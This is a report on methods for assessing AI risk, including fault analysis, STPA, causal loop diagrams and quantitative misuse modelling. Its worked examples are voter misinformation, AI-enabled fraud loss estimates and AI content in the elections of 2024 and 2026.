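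Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of a system's parts. For each part, the analyst writes down how it could fail, why, and what would happen as a result. The chatbot's search tool, for instance, might return last year's page because many sites still link to it. An extended version, FMECA, scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then combines the scores into a priority number that a product team can use to rank what to fix.

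FMEA is less useful for the model itself. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with a power grid, where engineers can diagram the generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts in this way. FMEA can also miss harm that arises when every part works as intended, because it looks for failures.

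### Control and feedback

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is meant for such cases. It is based on an accident model by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. In that model, according to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken component.

The analyst first lists losses that somebody would find unacceptable. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives polarisation as an example of a social loss. The analyst then identifies hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that could lead to a loss, such as a chatbot displaying outdated voting rules. The next step is to diagram who controls what and what feedback each controller receives, and to look for control actions that could lead to a hazard. *E-LENS* (2025) describes the remaining steps,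 in which the analyst works out what might cause each unsafe action and turns the findings into safety requirements.

Suppose the developer has a filter that sends election questions to an official website. The voter writes, "I just moved here, what do I need to sort out before November?" The filter looks for words such as "vote" and "ballot", finds none and lets the model answer. Every part worked as specified, but the filter's decision was unsafe. The control diagram would also show that feedback is missing, because the voter complains to the election office, which has no routine way of telling the developer. One safety requirement might be a channel for election offices to report errors, with a time limit for correcting them.

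STPA does not show how likely each path to harm is, and it takes a lot of expert time. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* notes that STPA is used mainly in safety-critical fields such as aviation. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes cost as the main obstacle to wider use. It presents a tool that uses language models for some of the work, then applies STPA to the tool itself, since an unreliable tool could introduce its own hazards.

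Causal loop diagrams show effects that feed back on themselves. The analyst lists quantities that can rise or fall and joins them with arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means the two quantities move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. A loop with an even number of minus signs, or none, reinforces change, while a loop with an odd number dampens it.

In the voting case, people who distrust the election office may rely more on chatbots (+) and receive more wrong dates (+). The office then turns more of them away (+), and distrust grows (+). This loop reinforces itself. A second loop could counteract it. More refusals lead to more news coverage (+), coverage makes people rely less on chatbots (−), and they receive fewer wrong dates. The diagram doesn't show which loop is stronger or how fast either one runs. Finding out would take data or a simulation.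 Plausible arrows are also easy to draw without evidence, and every arrow in this example is a guess.

### Versions made for AI

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into three layers, each taking in more context than the last. The capability layer covers the model and its technical components, the human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, and the systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the environment. If a chatbot answers questions about voter registration, for example, how often it gets deadlines wrong falls under capability, whether voters believe its answers and check them falls under human interaction, and any effects on turnout or trust in elections fall under systemic impact.

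Assessors can work on all the layers at once, since the layers are not steps in time. Someone drawing a path can use them to see what kind of evidence each step needs. Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of up to October 2023. Most tested capabilities, and few dealt with human interaction or systemic impact. A path built from those evaluations would have had good evidence for its first steps but very little for the rest.

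Their treatment of misinformation shows why the first layer is not enough. A count of false outputs can overstate the danger, because some false content, such as a video of a cat scuba diving, fools hardly anyone. The count can also understate the danger, because labelling some content as synthetic may make people more willing to believe unlabelled content, an effect that appears only in studies of people. Weidinger and colleagues add that researchers can anticipate societal harms before release but can measure them only once a system has been in wide use for some time.

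Wisakanto and colleagues offer a fuller procedure, adapted from the probabilistic risk assessment used in nuclear power and aerospace. They describe an AI system by its capabilities, its domain knowledge and its affordances, meaning the tools, access and surroundings that let it act. A path to harm can start from any of these, and each path has six elements. In the voting case, the elements might be as follows.

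| Element | In the voting case |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The chatbot's knowledge of election rules |
| Hazard close to the source | It states outdated rules with confidence |
| Intermediate steps | The voter accepts the date and misses the real deadline |
| Propagation operators | Correlation: everyone who asks may get the same wrong date |
| Hazard close to the harm | Election offices turn away eligible voters in large numbers |
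| Terminal aspect | Public institutions |

The most useful addition is a catalogue of propagation operators, which are ways a risk spreads or changes between steps, such as accumulation, correlation and deliberate exploitation. Neither tree above contained one, because both followed a single voter. If a thousand people in one district had the same wrong date for an election, they could affect a close contest, whereas the same number of people with different misconceptions would have little effect.

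Assessors then trace paths in both directions. In forward chaining, they start from a feature of the system and work out what it could lead to. In backward chaining, they start from a harm and work out what it would require. Event trees can help with the first and fault trees with the second. Wisakanto and colleagues also ask assessors to consider hazards from both incompetence and competence. The wrong deadline is an incompetence-based hazard, because the system fails at something people want. A chatbot that skilfully talks people out of voting would be a competence-based one. The researchers expect competence to cause the larger harms, but think standard tests are better at finding incompetence.

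The framework is designed for breadth over depth, so it may describe any one path in less detail than a specialist would. The 2025 version came with a spreadsheet that was still in early user testing. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that a thorough assessment takes considerable time and expertise, and that the examples in the spreadsheet may keep assessors from thinking of unusual risks.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a simpler format. It divides each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence, connected by a flowchart that marks where to intervene. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI tool for designing biological agents, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Upstream measures limit what the tool can do, and downstream measures make a pandemic less likely or less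 severe. Such a flowchart takes little time to draw and makes it obvious when all the safeguards are at one end. However, it covers only one scenario per risk, and Chin gives no probabilities.

### Failures that nobody lists

Critics object that a general-purpose model can fail in more ways than anyone could map. Wisakanto and colleagues largely agree, and compare mapping these failures to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Weidinger and colleagues point out that the developer of a general-purpose model may not know who will use it or for what.

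Both groups reply that an assessor can still search methodically. Wisakanto and colleagues go through a system's features one at a time, asking what would become possible if that feature were as strong as it plausibly could be and the others stayed the same. Weidinger and colleagues suggest mapping "critical user journeys", the steps a person takes with a product to reach a goal, beginning with high-risk uses such as registering to vote after moving house. Neither method guarantees a complete list, and both groups also want other evidence, such as monitoring after release.

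For at least some risks, it works better to start from the harm and trace the path backwards. A chatbot could mislead a voter in countless ways, but far fewer things can stop that voter from casting a valid ballot: missing the registration deadline, going to the wrong place, coming at the wrong time, lacking a document or spoiling the ballot. A safeguard close to the harm, such as election-day registration, also works against causes that nobody foresaw. But someone other than the developer often controls such safeguards, so the developer can't count on them when deciding whether to release a model.

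### Slow social change

A chain of events describes an attack, in which somebody takes a series of deliberate steps, better than it describes gradual change. In Chin's flowcharts, the cyberattack scenario has a clear event in the middle, but environmental harm has no single triggering event, and almost anything could trigger geopolitical conflict. Where AI gradually displaces human labour, the hazard is a generally capable system, which most people want, so little can be done early in the path to prevent the harm.

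Paz (2025) takes the objection further in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, arguing that risk-based regulation wrongly assumes that people can list risks in advance and that causes have stable effects. Paz's evidence comes from research on why engineering students drop out. After a teachers' strike delayed classes, some students never caught up because the curriculum was rigid. Paz expects AI companies to adapt to rules as students adapt to a curriculum, for example by reorganising their products to stay below a regulatory threshold, and wants regulators to simulate such responses before acting.

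The warning about adaptation is sound, but the evidence about students doesn't show how often paths drawn for AI are wrong. An assessor can also choose a diagram that fits the problem. Chin recommends STPA for nonlinear risks, and a causal loop diagram can be used where a tree is inadequate. In the voting case, a tree is adequate for one voter and one deadline. But chatbots might also draw readers away from local newspapers over a decade, until few reporters are left to publicise a new deadline. Tracing that path requires a causal loop diagram, and probably yearly data on readership and trust.

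### The analyst's choices

Two careful people can draw different fault trees for the same risk. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, found that people barely noticed what a tree left out and judged a branch more important when it was shown as two separate branches. In the voting tree, a developer could split item D into the friend, the post and the leaflet, which would make the chatbot look like a minor cause. A critic could instead split the chatbot's errors, which would make them look more important.

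The choice of steps can also determine which remedies people consider. Chin's flowchart for environmental harm runs in a line from demand for AI, through data centres and carbon-intensive power, to the damage. It leaves out the rebound effect that Schön and colleagues described, so more efficient data centres seem like a simple solution.

Some of these differences are harmless. Teaching material from the University of Nottingham shows that fault trees of different shapes can represent the same logic, in which case they have identical minimal cut sets. Comparing cut sets ignores differences in layout, but it can't reveal a cause that both analysts left out.

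Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that several assessors work independently, write down their assumptions and discuss large disagreements. The team then keeps the highest estimate that remains after the discussion, which guards against complacency but tends to push the result upwards. Touzet and colleagues warn against replacing scenarios with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Its writers look for evidence that supports the claim, and they can make a persuasive argument without examining some plausible failures.

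The reviewers should include people who know the later steps, since AI developers mostly know the early ones. An election official looking at the voting tree might ask about provisional ballots, which some voters can cast while officials check whether they are registered.

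## How probabilities and losses are put on a path, with fraud as the example

A path shows how a harm could come about. To estimate how much harm to expect, an assessor has to put a number on each step and combine the numbers. Impersonation fraud is a convenient example because the path is short and the harm can be measured in dollars. A criminal poses as a relative, a manager or a bank, and the victim sends money. Criminals did this long before generative models existed, so the assessor also has to estimate how much the models add to the losses.

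### The basic formula

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the harm from deliberate misuse by multiplying four factors:

Expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × loss per success

They count actors and attempts separately because a model can draw in newcomers and can also let experienced criminals work faster. The probability of success is itself a product, with one term for each step:

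P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance that a step works once the earlier steps have worked. If p₁ is the chance that a target answers the telephone, p₂ is the chance that someone who has answered believes the caller. People who answer may be much more or less likely to believe the caller than the average member of the public.

Every number in the following table is invented. The call-back in the last column means that the bank telephones the customer before releasing an unusual payment.

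| | Without AI | With AI | With AI and a bank call-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Attempts by each per year | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that the target answers | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that the target believes the story | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chance that the payment goes through | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Loss per success | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Successful frauds per year | 5,000 | 24,000 | 12,000 |
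| Expected yearly loss | $10 million | $48 million | $24 million |

The loss with AI is 4.8 times the baseline, even though no factor more than doubles, because the factors multiply (1.2 × 2 × 2 = 4.8). Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so an analyst can use them to divide the increase among the factors. The extra fraudsters account for about 12% of it, and the extra attempts and the more convincing stories account for about 44% each.

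Some paths include more than one route to the same step. Suppose a fraudster can reach a target by email with probability 0.3 or by telephone with probability 0.2. If the fraudster tries both, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44. If trying one rules out the other, the chance is 0.3 if the fraudster picks email and 0.2 if the fraudster picks telephone.

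### What the model adds

The marginal risk in the example is $48 million minus $10 million, or $38 million a year, but the right baseline depends on the decision. A bank deciding whether to introduce call-backs should compare $48 million with $24 million. If banks already make these calls, the loss without AI is $5 million rather than $10 million, so a developer deciding whether to release a model should compare $24 million with $5 million.

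Marginal risk became central to the debate over open models, whose weights anyone can download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a six-step analysis. The analyst identifies the threat, establishes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When they checked earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found that for many of the threats there was too little evidence to say how much risk open models added. For fraud, the analysis would start with what a criminal can already do with a telephone, a search engine and a closed model.

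Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that many developers compare new models with earlier AI systems rather than with a world without them, so a growing risk can come to seem normal. If ten successive models each raised fraud losses by 10%, each release would look minor, but together they would raise losses by about 160%.

A developer that wants to know what withholding one model would achieve should compare it with the models criminals can already get. A government that wants to know what generative models cost the public needs a baseline from before criminals used them, which is becoming harder to establish. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues expect data on attacks made without AI to become scarce as criminals build AI into their work in ways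 outsiders can't see.

### What official figures show about AI and fraud

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on internet crime in 2025. It received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). PPC Land reported that losses from all internet crime rose 26% in a year to $20.877 billion. AI-related complaints accounted for about 4% of those losses.

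The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. The difference is probably due more to the type of fraud than to AI. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and they cost victims more in total than any other type of internet crime.

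The $893 million covers losses in complaints that refer to AI. It is not an estimate of marginal risk, and it could be too high or too low. It misses victims who never realised that a voice or photograph was fake and those who told nobody, and the FBI said the figure may be too low. But some of the victims it includes would have lost the same money to a fraudster who didn't use AI, and a victim who suspects AI may be mistaken.

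Figures for earlier years don't show how much AI added to losses. Reported losses to investment scams rose from $6.5 billion in 2024 (Axios, *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year*, 2025) to $8.6 billion in 2025. Even if all of the $632 million were new in 2025 and due to AI, it would explain less than a third of the rise. Either other causes were more important, or most of the AI use doesn't appear in the complaints. Losses to business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment, grew more slowly, from $2.7 billion to $3 billion. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) also lists $797.9 million lost to people impersonating the government, with or without AI.

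Estimates of unreported fraud depend heavily on the share of fraud that victims are assumed to report. The Consumer Federation of America put the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion and the cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times what victims reported to the FBI, so the federation presumably used the same multiplier for each. If victims of AI-enabled fraud report it more often than other victims do, the $6.3 billion is too high, and if they report it less often, it is too low.

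These figures are also hard to use in the formula because they cover successful frauds and the money lost, but include hardly anything about how many criminals were at work or how many attempts failed. A thousand busy fraudsters with poor stories could produce the same total as a hundred with excellent ones.

### Experiments and cases

Experiments can measure single steps. Jackson and colleagues describe one in which Heiding and colleagues (2024) automated the research and writing for targeted phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link or giving up information. Recipients clicked in 54% of cases, compared with 12% for traditional phishing messages. Emails written by human experts did about as well as the automated ones.

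The marginal effect in this experiment depends on how the fraudster would have worked without AI. For a criminal who used to send everyone the same message, the click rate is 4.5 times as high. For a skilled one who already researched each target, the click rate hardly changes but the work becomes cheaper, so the effect should be counted under attempts per actor. A click is only one step towards a loss, since the victim must still hand over a password or money.

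The result was higher than some analysts had expected. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 modelling exercise in which AI matched human experts only under optimistic assumptions about AI progress. The experts' click rate in that exercise was 30%.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners judged a cloned voice and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. These results support a higher probability for the step at which the target believes the caller. They don't show how many people would then send money, which also depends on the caller's story, the sum requested and whether the target phones the real person first.

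A formula with a single average loss can account for very large frauds only if somebody has estimated how often they happen. In early 2024, for example, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were fakes. That loss equals about 12,500 of the $2,000 frauds in the invented example.

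Other cases are relevant to the number of actors. Jackson and colleagues recount an investigation by the AI company Anthropic into a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month in early 2025, demanding up to $500,000. They also describe North Korean operatives with little programming ability who used AI to hold engineering jobs at large American companies. In both cases, AI seems to have supplied expertise that the people lacked. But a company investigating misuse of its own product sees only the people it catches, so these reports can't show how many newcomers there are.

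Phishing has certainly grown. An industry group counted about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, just over four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. But ChatGPT came out only halfway through that period, and Jackson and colleagues warn that security companies have a commercial reason to overstate threats. The count is therefore poor evidence of how much AI has increased phishing attempts.

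### How experts supply the missing numbers

Murray and colleagues fill such gaps by structured expert elicitation, meaning a fixed procedure for collecting probability estimates from specialists. It forms part of a method with six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each one down into the factors of the formula.
3. Estimate every factor for a world without AI.
4. Choose measurements that indicate what an AI model can do.
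5. Ask experts how each factor would change if criminals had a model with given results on those measurements.
6. Combine the estimates.

The analysts first combine types of actor, target and attack. For cyber offence this gave 560 combinations, so they discarded unrealistic ones and favoured those with a record of past attacks. Scenarios with such a record are easier to estimate, but favouring them can exclude a new kind of attack that AI makes possible.

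In the second step, analysts must decide how much detail to use. An expert can estimate the probability that the target believes the caller more easily than the probability that the fraud succeeds. But if analysts divide the step further, into the voice, the story and the caller's manner, they may leave out other reasons people believe a caller, which an expert judging the whole step would have considered.

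For the baseline, Murray and colleagues use past rates, case studies and a specialist's review. They tested one reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, though the test involved only one person and planted errors.

The fourth step mostly uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for AI models. They are cheap and allow comparisons between models. A controlled experiment with real users would provide better evidence, but it costs more and its results go out of date when a new model appears.

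In the fifth step, experts answer a conditional question, which for fraud might be "If this is the hardest task that a model can reliably complete, what share of targets would believe a fraudster who uses it?" Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. This procedure, called the IDEA protocol, is a version of the Delphi method in which the experts discuss their first answers as a group before revising them. It is meant to reduce overconfidence. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field in question.

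### From best guesses to a distribution

The sixth step turns each set of answers into a probability distribution. For a quantity that must lie between 0 and 1, Murray and colleagues use a Beta distribution. It has two parameters, α and β, and the probability of a value x is proportional to:

x^(α−1) × (1 − x)^(β−1)

Suppose an expert's best guess for the share of targets who believe an AI-assisted story is 0.10, but the share could plausibly be half or twice that. A Beta distribution with α = 4 and β = 28 fits this fairly well. It peaks at 0.10, and 90% of its probability lies between about 0.045 and 0.23. Its mean, α/(α + β), is higher, at 0.125, because the distribution extends further above its peak than below it. Using the mean instead of the best guess raises the expected loss in the invented example from $48 million to $60 million.

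Dollar losses and numbers of actors have no natural upper limit of 1. For these, Murray and colleagues use a PERT distribution, a stretched form of the Beta with a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is:

μ = (a + 4m + b)/6

If a successful fraud most often costs $2,000 but can cost anything from $500 to $12,500, the mean is $3,500. With that mean, the expected loss with AI is $105 million. The baseline should use the same mean, which would raise it from $10 million to $17.5 million. An analyst who adjusted only the estimate with AI would exaggerate the marginal risk.

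Real risk models have many uncertain factors, so analysts combine them with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value from each factor's distribution, puts the values into the formula and records the result. It repeats this thousands of times. The analysts can then report the average result or the share of results above $100 million.

Murray and colleagues take all the values in one run from the same expert. If that expert is pessimistic about everything, all the values in the run are pessimistic, and another expert's optimism doesn't offset them.

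The spread of the results represents uncertainty about the average year's losses, not how much losses vary from year to year. So if 20% of the runs exceed $100 million, there isn't necessarily a 20% chance that next year's losses will. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably underestimates risk where a few enormous losses dominate, and they recommend modelling those separately. The Arup fraud is an example of such a loss.

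### What the method produced for cyber offence

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of them, ransomware against small companies. The researchers invited 43 experts, and nine took part. Each was asked for up to 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI capability.

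For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked a language model to answer as five imaginary cybersecurity experts. They compared these simulated experts with the human ones on the ransomware scenario. The two groups' probability estimates differed by no more than 6% on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The formula multiplies the estimates together, so these gaps compounded, and the human experts' figure for the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

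The human estimates had problems too. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated risk was higher with the best AI models of October 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for amateur phishing. The simulated experts explained that AI could already write personal emails and gather information about targets. This agrees with the click experiment but adds little independent support, because the language model that simulated the experts had probably learned from the same literature, and the two benchmarks behind the estimates test hacking skills, not persuasion.

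In the two remaining scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts thought that the AI of the time might mislead or hinder skilled attackers. But part of the fall came from the shape of the distributions. The baseline distributions were wide and lopsided, with a few very high values that pulled up the mean. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges, so the mean dropped even where they expected AI to make little difference. Murray and colleagues report this and advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

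### When factors move together

The formula multiplies averages, which is correct only if the factors vary independently. Suppose AI multiplies both the number of attempts and the chance that a target believes the story. Each multiplier is either 1 or 3, with equal probability, so each has a mean of 2. Multiplying the means gives 4. But if the two always move together, the product is 1 half the time and 9 the other half, and its mean is 5. The general rule for two factors X and Y is:

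mean of XY = (mean of X × mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The covariance measures how far the two rise and fall together, and here it is 1. An analyst who assumed independence would understate the average loss by a fifth. More seriously, the analyst would put the probability of the worst case, a ninefold increase, at one in four instead of one in two.

Fraud factors probably move together. A model that writes more convincing messages also writes them faster, and higher profits attract more criminals. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the link between the chance of success and the number of actors. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues call independence a common assumption with little justification. They explain that analysts make it because they would otherwise have to estimate the relationship between every pair of factors that might be related, and there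 are ten such pairs with five factors and 45 with ten.

A Bayesian network can represent these relationships. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow runs from one quantity to another that depends on it. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. In the example with the multipliers, the analyst could add a node for the quality of criminals' AI tools, with arrows to both multipliers. Both multipliers are 3 if the tools are good and 1 if they are not. The network then gives the correct mean of 5.

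The network also shows how new evidence should change an estimate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that fraudsters widely use good voice-cloning tools. If they do, 10% of targets believe the story, and if not, 5% do. The overall estimate is 6.5%. Banks then report a sharp rise in complaints about familiar voices, which had an 80% chance of happening if the tools were in wide use and a 20% chance otherwise. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of wide use becomes:

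(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

The estimated share of targets who believe the story rises to about 8.2%, and the expected loss rises with it.

Jackson and colleagues propose using such networks to judge when AI has made cyber threats intolerable. In their phishing example, they suggest nodes for the realism of AI-written content, the targeting of victims, the automation of attacks and the number of attacks, with evidence from tests, crime data and experts. An analyst could vary one node at a time to see which matters most, or start from a bad outcome and ask what most likely caused it. They only sketch the example and don't estimate phishing risk.

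They present Bayesian networks as better suited to scarce data than Monte Carlo simulation, but the two methods can be combined. Murray and colleagues run their simulations on a simple Bayesian network that leaves out many of the links between factors. A fuller network would need many more probabilities. If a node depends on five others with four possible states each, its probability table has 1,024 rows. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, so they can't directly show fraudsters and banks adapting to each other.

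### Where the method stops

The formula suits harms such as fraud, which have an identifiable actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable loss. It is a poor fit for job losses caused by AI, because no one could sensibly count the "attempts" that lead to them. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for bias or labour-market effects. The workshop paper also excludes job displacement and algorithmic bias. It concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons and some forms of loss of control, though it suggests that some of the same questions would arise elsewhere.

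Even within its scope, the method covers only selected scenarios, so some workshop participants thought the results were best read as lower bounds. A lower bound can help a bank decide which fraud to tackle first, but it can't show that a model is safe to release.

### Whether explicit numbers mislead

Critics say such estimates make guesses look accurate. The workshop participants partly agreed, warning that a more detailed model can create a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor, because its results then depend on many weak assumptions. The results are also hard to check, because there is no record of past cases against which to compare the estimated probability of an unprecedented catastrophe. Simulating experts with a language model is also circular, because a language model then helps to estimate the danger of language models.

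Murray and colleagues reply that explicit numbers let people see exactly where they disagree. Two people may agree that AI "significantly" increases fraud even though one means a 10% increase and the other a tenfold one. A number is also easier to prove wrong than a prediction of a "significant" rise, which could fit almost any outcome. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in losses and the yearly figures barely change, its builders have to revise it.

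Assessors can compromise between a precise figure and a vague word. Touzet and colleagues point to the UK's National Risk Register, which places risks as different as pandemics and cyberattacks in broad bands of likelihood and impact. The workshop paper suggests building several models on different assumptions and comparing them. The models may give different total losses but still rank the possible remedies in the same order, and that ranking may be enough to make a decision.

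In the fraud example, explicit numbers are much easier to justify for the effect of the call-back than for the total loss. The $48 million estimate depends on every guess in the table, and reasonable changes to two of them raised it to $105 million. But the call-back halves the loss in either case, because the number of fraudsters, their attempts and the average loss all cancel out of the comparison. A bank could test this effect in a trial without knowing the other numbers.

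The comparison holds only if the other factors stay the same. If fraudsters responded to call-backs by making twice as many attempts, the loss would return to $48 million. They might also coach victims on what to tell the bank, which would make call-backs less effective. A bank that introduces call-backs should therefore keep measuring attempts as well as losses, and risk assessors should state how they assume fraudsters will respond.

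## False and synthetic content in public information

The harm from false public information is harder to identify than a financial loss from fraud, because someone who changes their vote or stops trusting election officials may have many other reasons for doing so. The path to this harm has six steps. It can start with a deliberate campaign, in which someone uses a model to make content meant to mislead, or with ordinary use, in which someone asks a chatbot an honest question about the news or voting and gets a wrong answer.

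| Step | Deliberate campaign | Wrong chatbot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Production | An operator generates articles, images or videos | The model relies on old training data or a poor source |
| Distribution | Accounts post the content, outlets publish it or a campaign buys airtime | The app delivers the answer to the person who asked |
| Exposure | The content competes with everything else people could watch or read | The user almost certainly reads it |
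| Belief | Viewers may distrust the source or already disagree | The user asked because they didn't know |
| Action | Someone votes differently, stays at home or threatens an official | Someone misses a deadline or brings the wrong document |
| Damage to institutions | People reject a fair result or an accurate report | Election offices turn voters away, and news outlets get the blame for errors they didn't make |

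A campaign has to win an audience, whereas a chatbot already has one.

### AI content in the elections of 2024 and 2026

Generative models change the production of false content the most. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, describes a "cost collapse" in which a written prompt can now do work that once needed a video editor or a voice actor. An operator can make thousands of versions of a message, test which ones people respond to, and tailor them to small groups that never see one another's versions. Ferrara supports this mostly with reasoning and selected cases, which show what is possible but not how common it is.

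The 2024 elections were the first large test. In January, automated phone calls imitating President Biden's voice tried to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary, according to PBS in *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024) reviewed 78 uses of AI in elections worldwide, collected by the magazine Wired, and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought people could have made the deceptive items cheaply without AI. The collection contains only what journalists noticed, so it would miss a fake that circulated in private messages. It also can't show whether anyone changed their vote.

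By the US midterm elections of November 2026, AI had moved into mainstream political advertising. In *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project counted 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May, with about $20 million spent on them, and 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent. By 11 October the project had found 220 ads and more than $137 million in spending, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. For 2024 it had found less than $50,000 in spending. After the election, Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that total spending was more than 3,000 times that of 2024, and that groups affiliated with Republicans were behind 90% of the ads.

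These sums measure what campaigns paid to show ads containing some AI material, which could be as harmless as a generated handshake in place of stock footage. At the other extreme, an ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed a fake version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. The October figures work out at about $620,000 per ad, which campaigns had to pay to reach an audience even though AI may have made the images cheap to produce.

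Greenwood (2026) reported in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that only 27% of the ads found by October carried an AI disclaimer, and that only 30 states require one. No federal rule requires one. In September, ads without a disclaimer made up 69% of the ads but 78% of the spending, so campaigns spent more, on average, on each undisclosed ad. The share of all AI ads with a disclaimer is probably below 27%, because the Wesleyan researchers find AI ads partly by searching for disclaimers and may miss undisclosed ads with convincing footage.

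### Influence operations and their reach

Covert operations, in which a government or a hired company hides behind false identities, have more trouble finding an audience. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI described five operations that had used its models, linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. It rated them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to 6, for an operation that leads to a policy response or a call for violence. None scored above 2, meaning none had reached real audiences on more than one platform. Some used the models to write replies to their own posts, which made the posts look popular but attracted few real people.

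In October 2026, OpenAI reported an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists, write articles in their names and offer almost 100 fabricated stories to small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, as saying that the copy read authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish it. Publication in a real newspaper gives an operation existing readers, which the 2024 operations lacked. It also makes editors who accept freelance work an important safeguard. OpenAI can see what operators type into ChatGPT, but it is poorly placed to measure how many people read the stories or whether they believed them.

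### From exposure to belief and action

Bengio and colleagues report that AI-written text can be as effective as text written by people in experiments, but participants in an experiment read what the researchers give them. In a campaign, people often know that the content comes from one side and may know that it is fake. In a survey that Greenwood cites, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to use AI to show an opponent saying something they never said. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites growing evidence that AI ads can backfire on the candidate who runs them. But Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, warned in an interview with Rogelberg that people who recognise an ad as AI-generated may still absorb its false claims.

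Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* describes a method for deciding which false content could lead to harm. The fact-checking charity and the University of Westminster examined 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered content, which people in the UK saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The analysts first asked whether each item would give people a substantively false understanding or was only narrowly inaccurate. They then asked whether that false understanding could contribute to specific consequences in eight areas, including social unrest, abuse, financial loss, damage to health, and people's willingness to deal with the police and courts.

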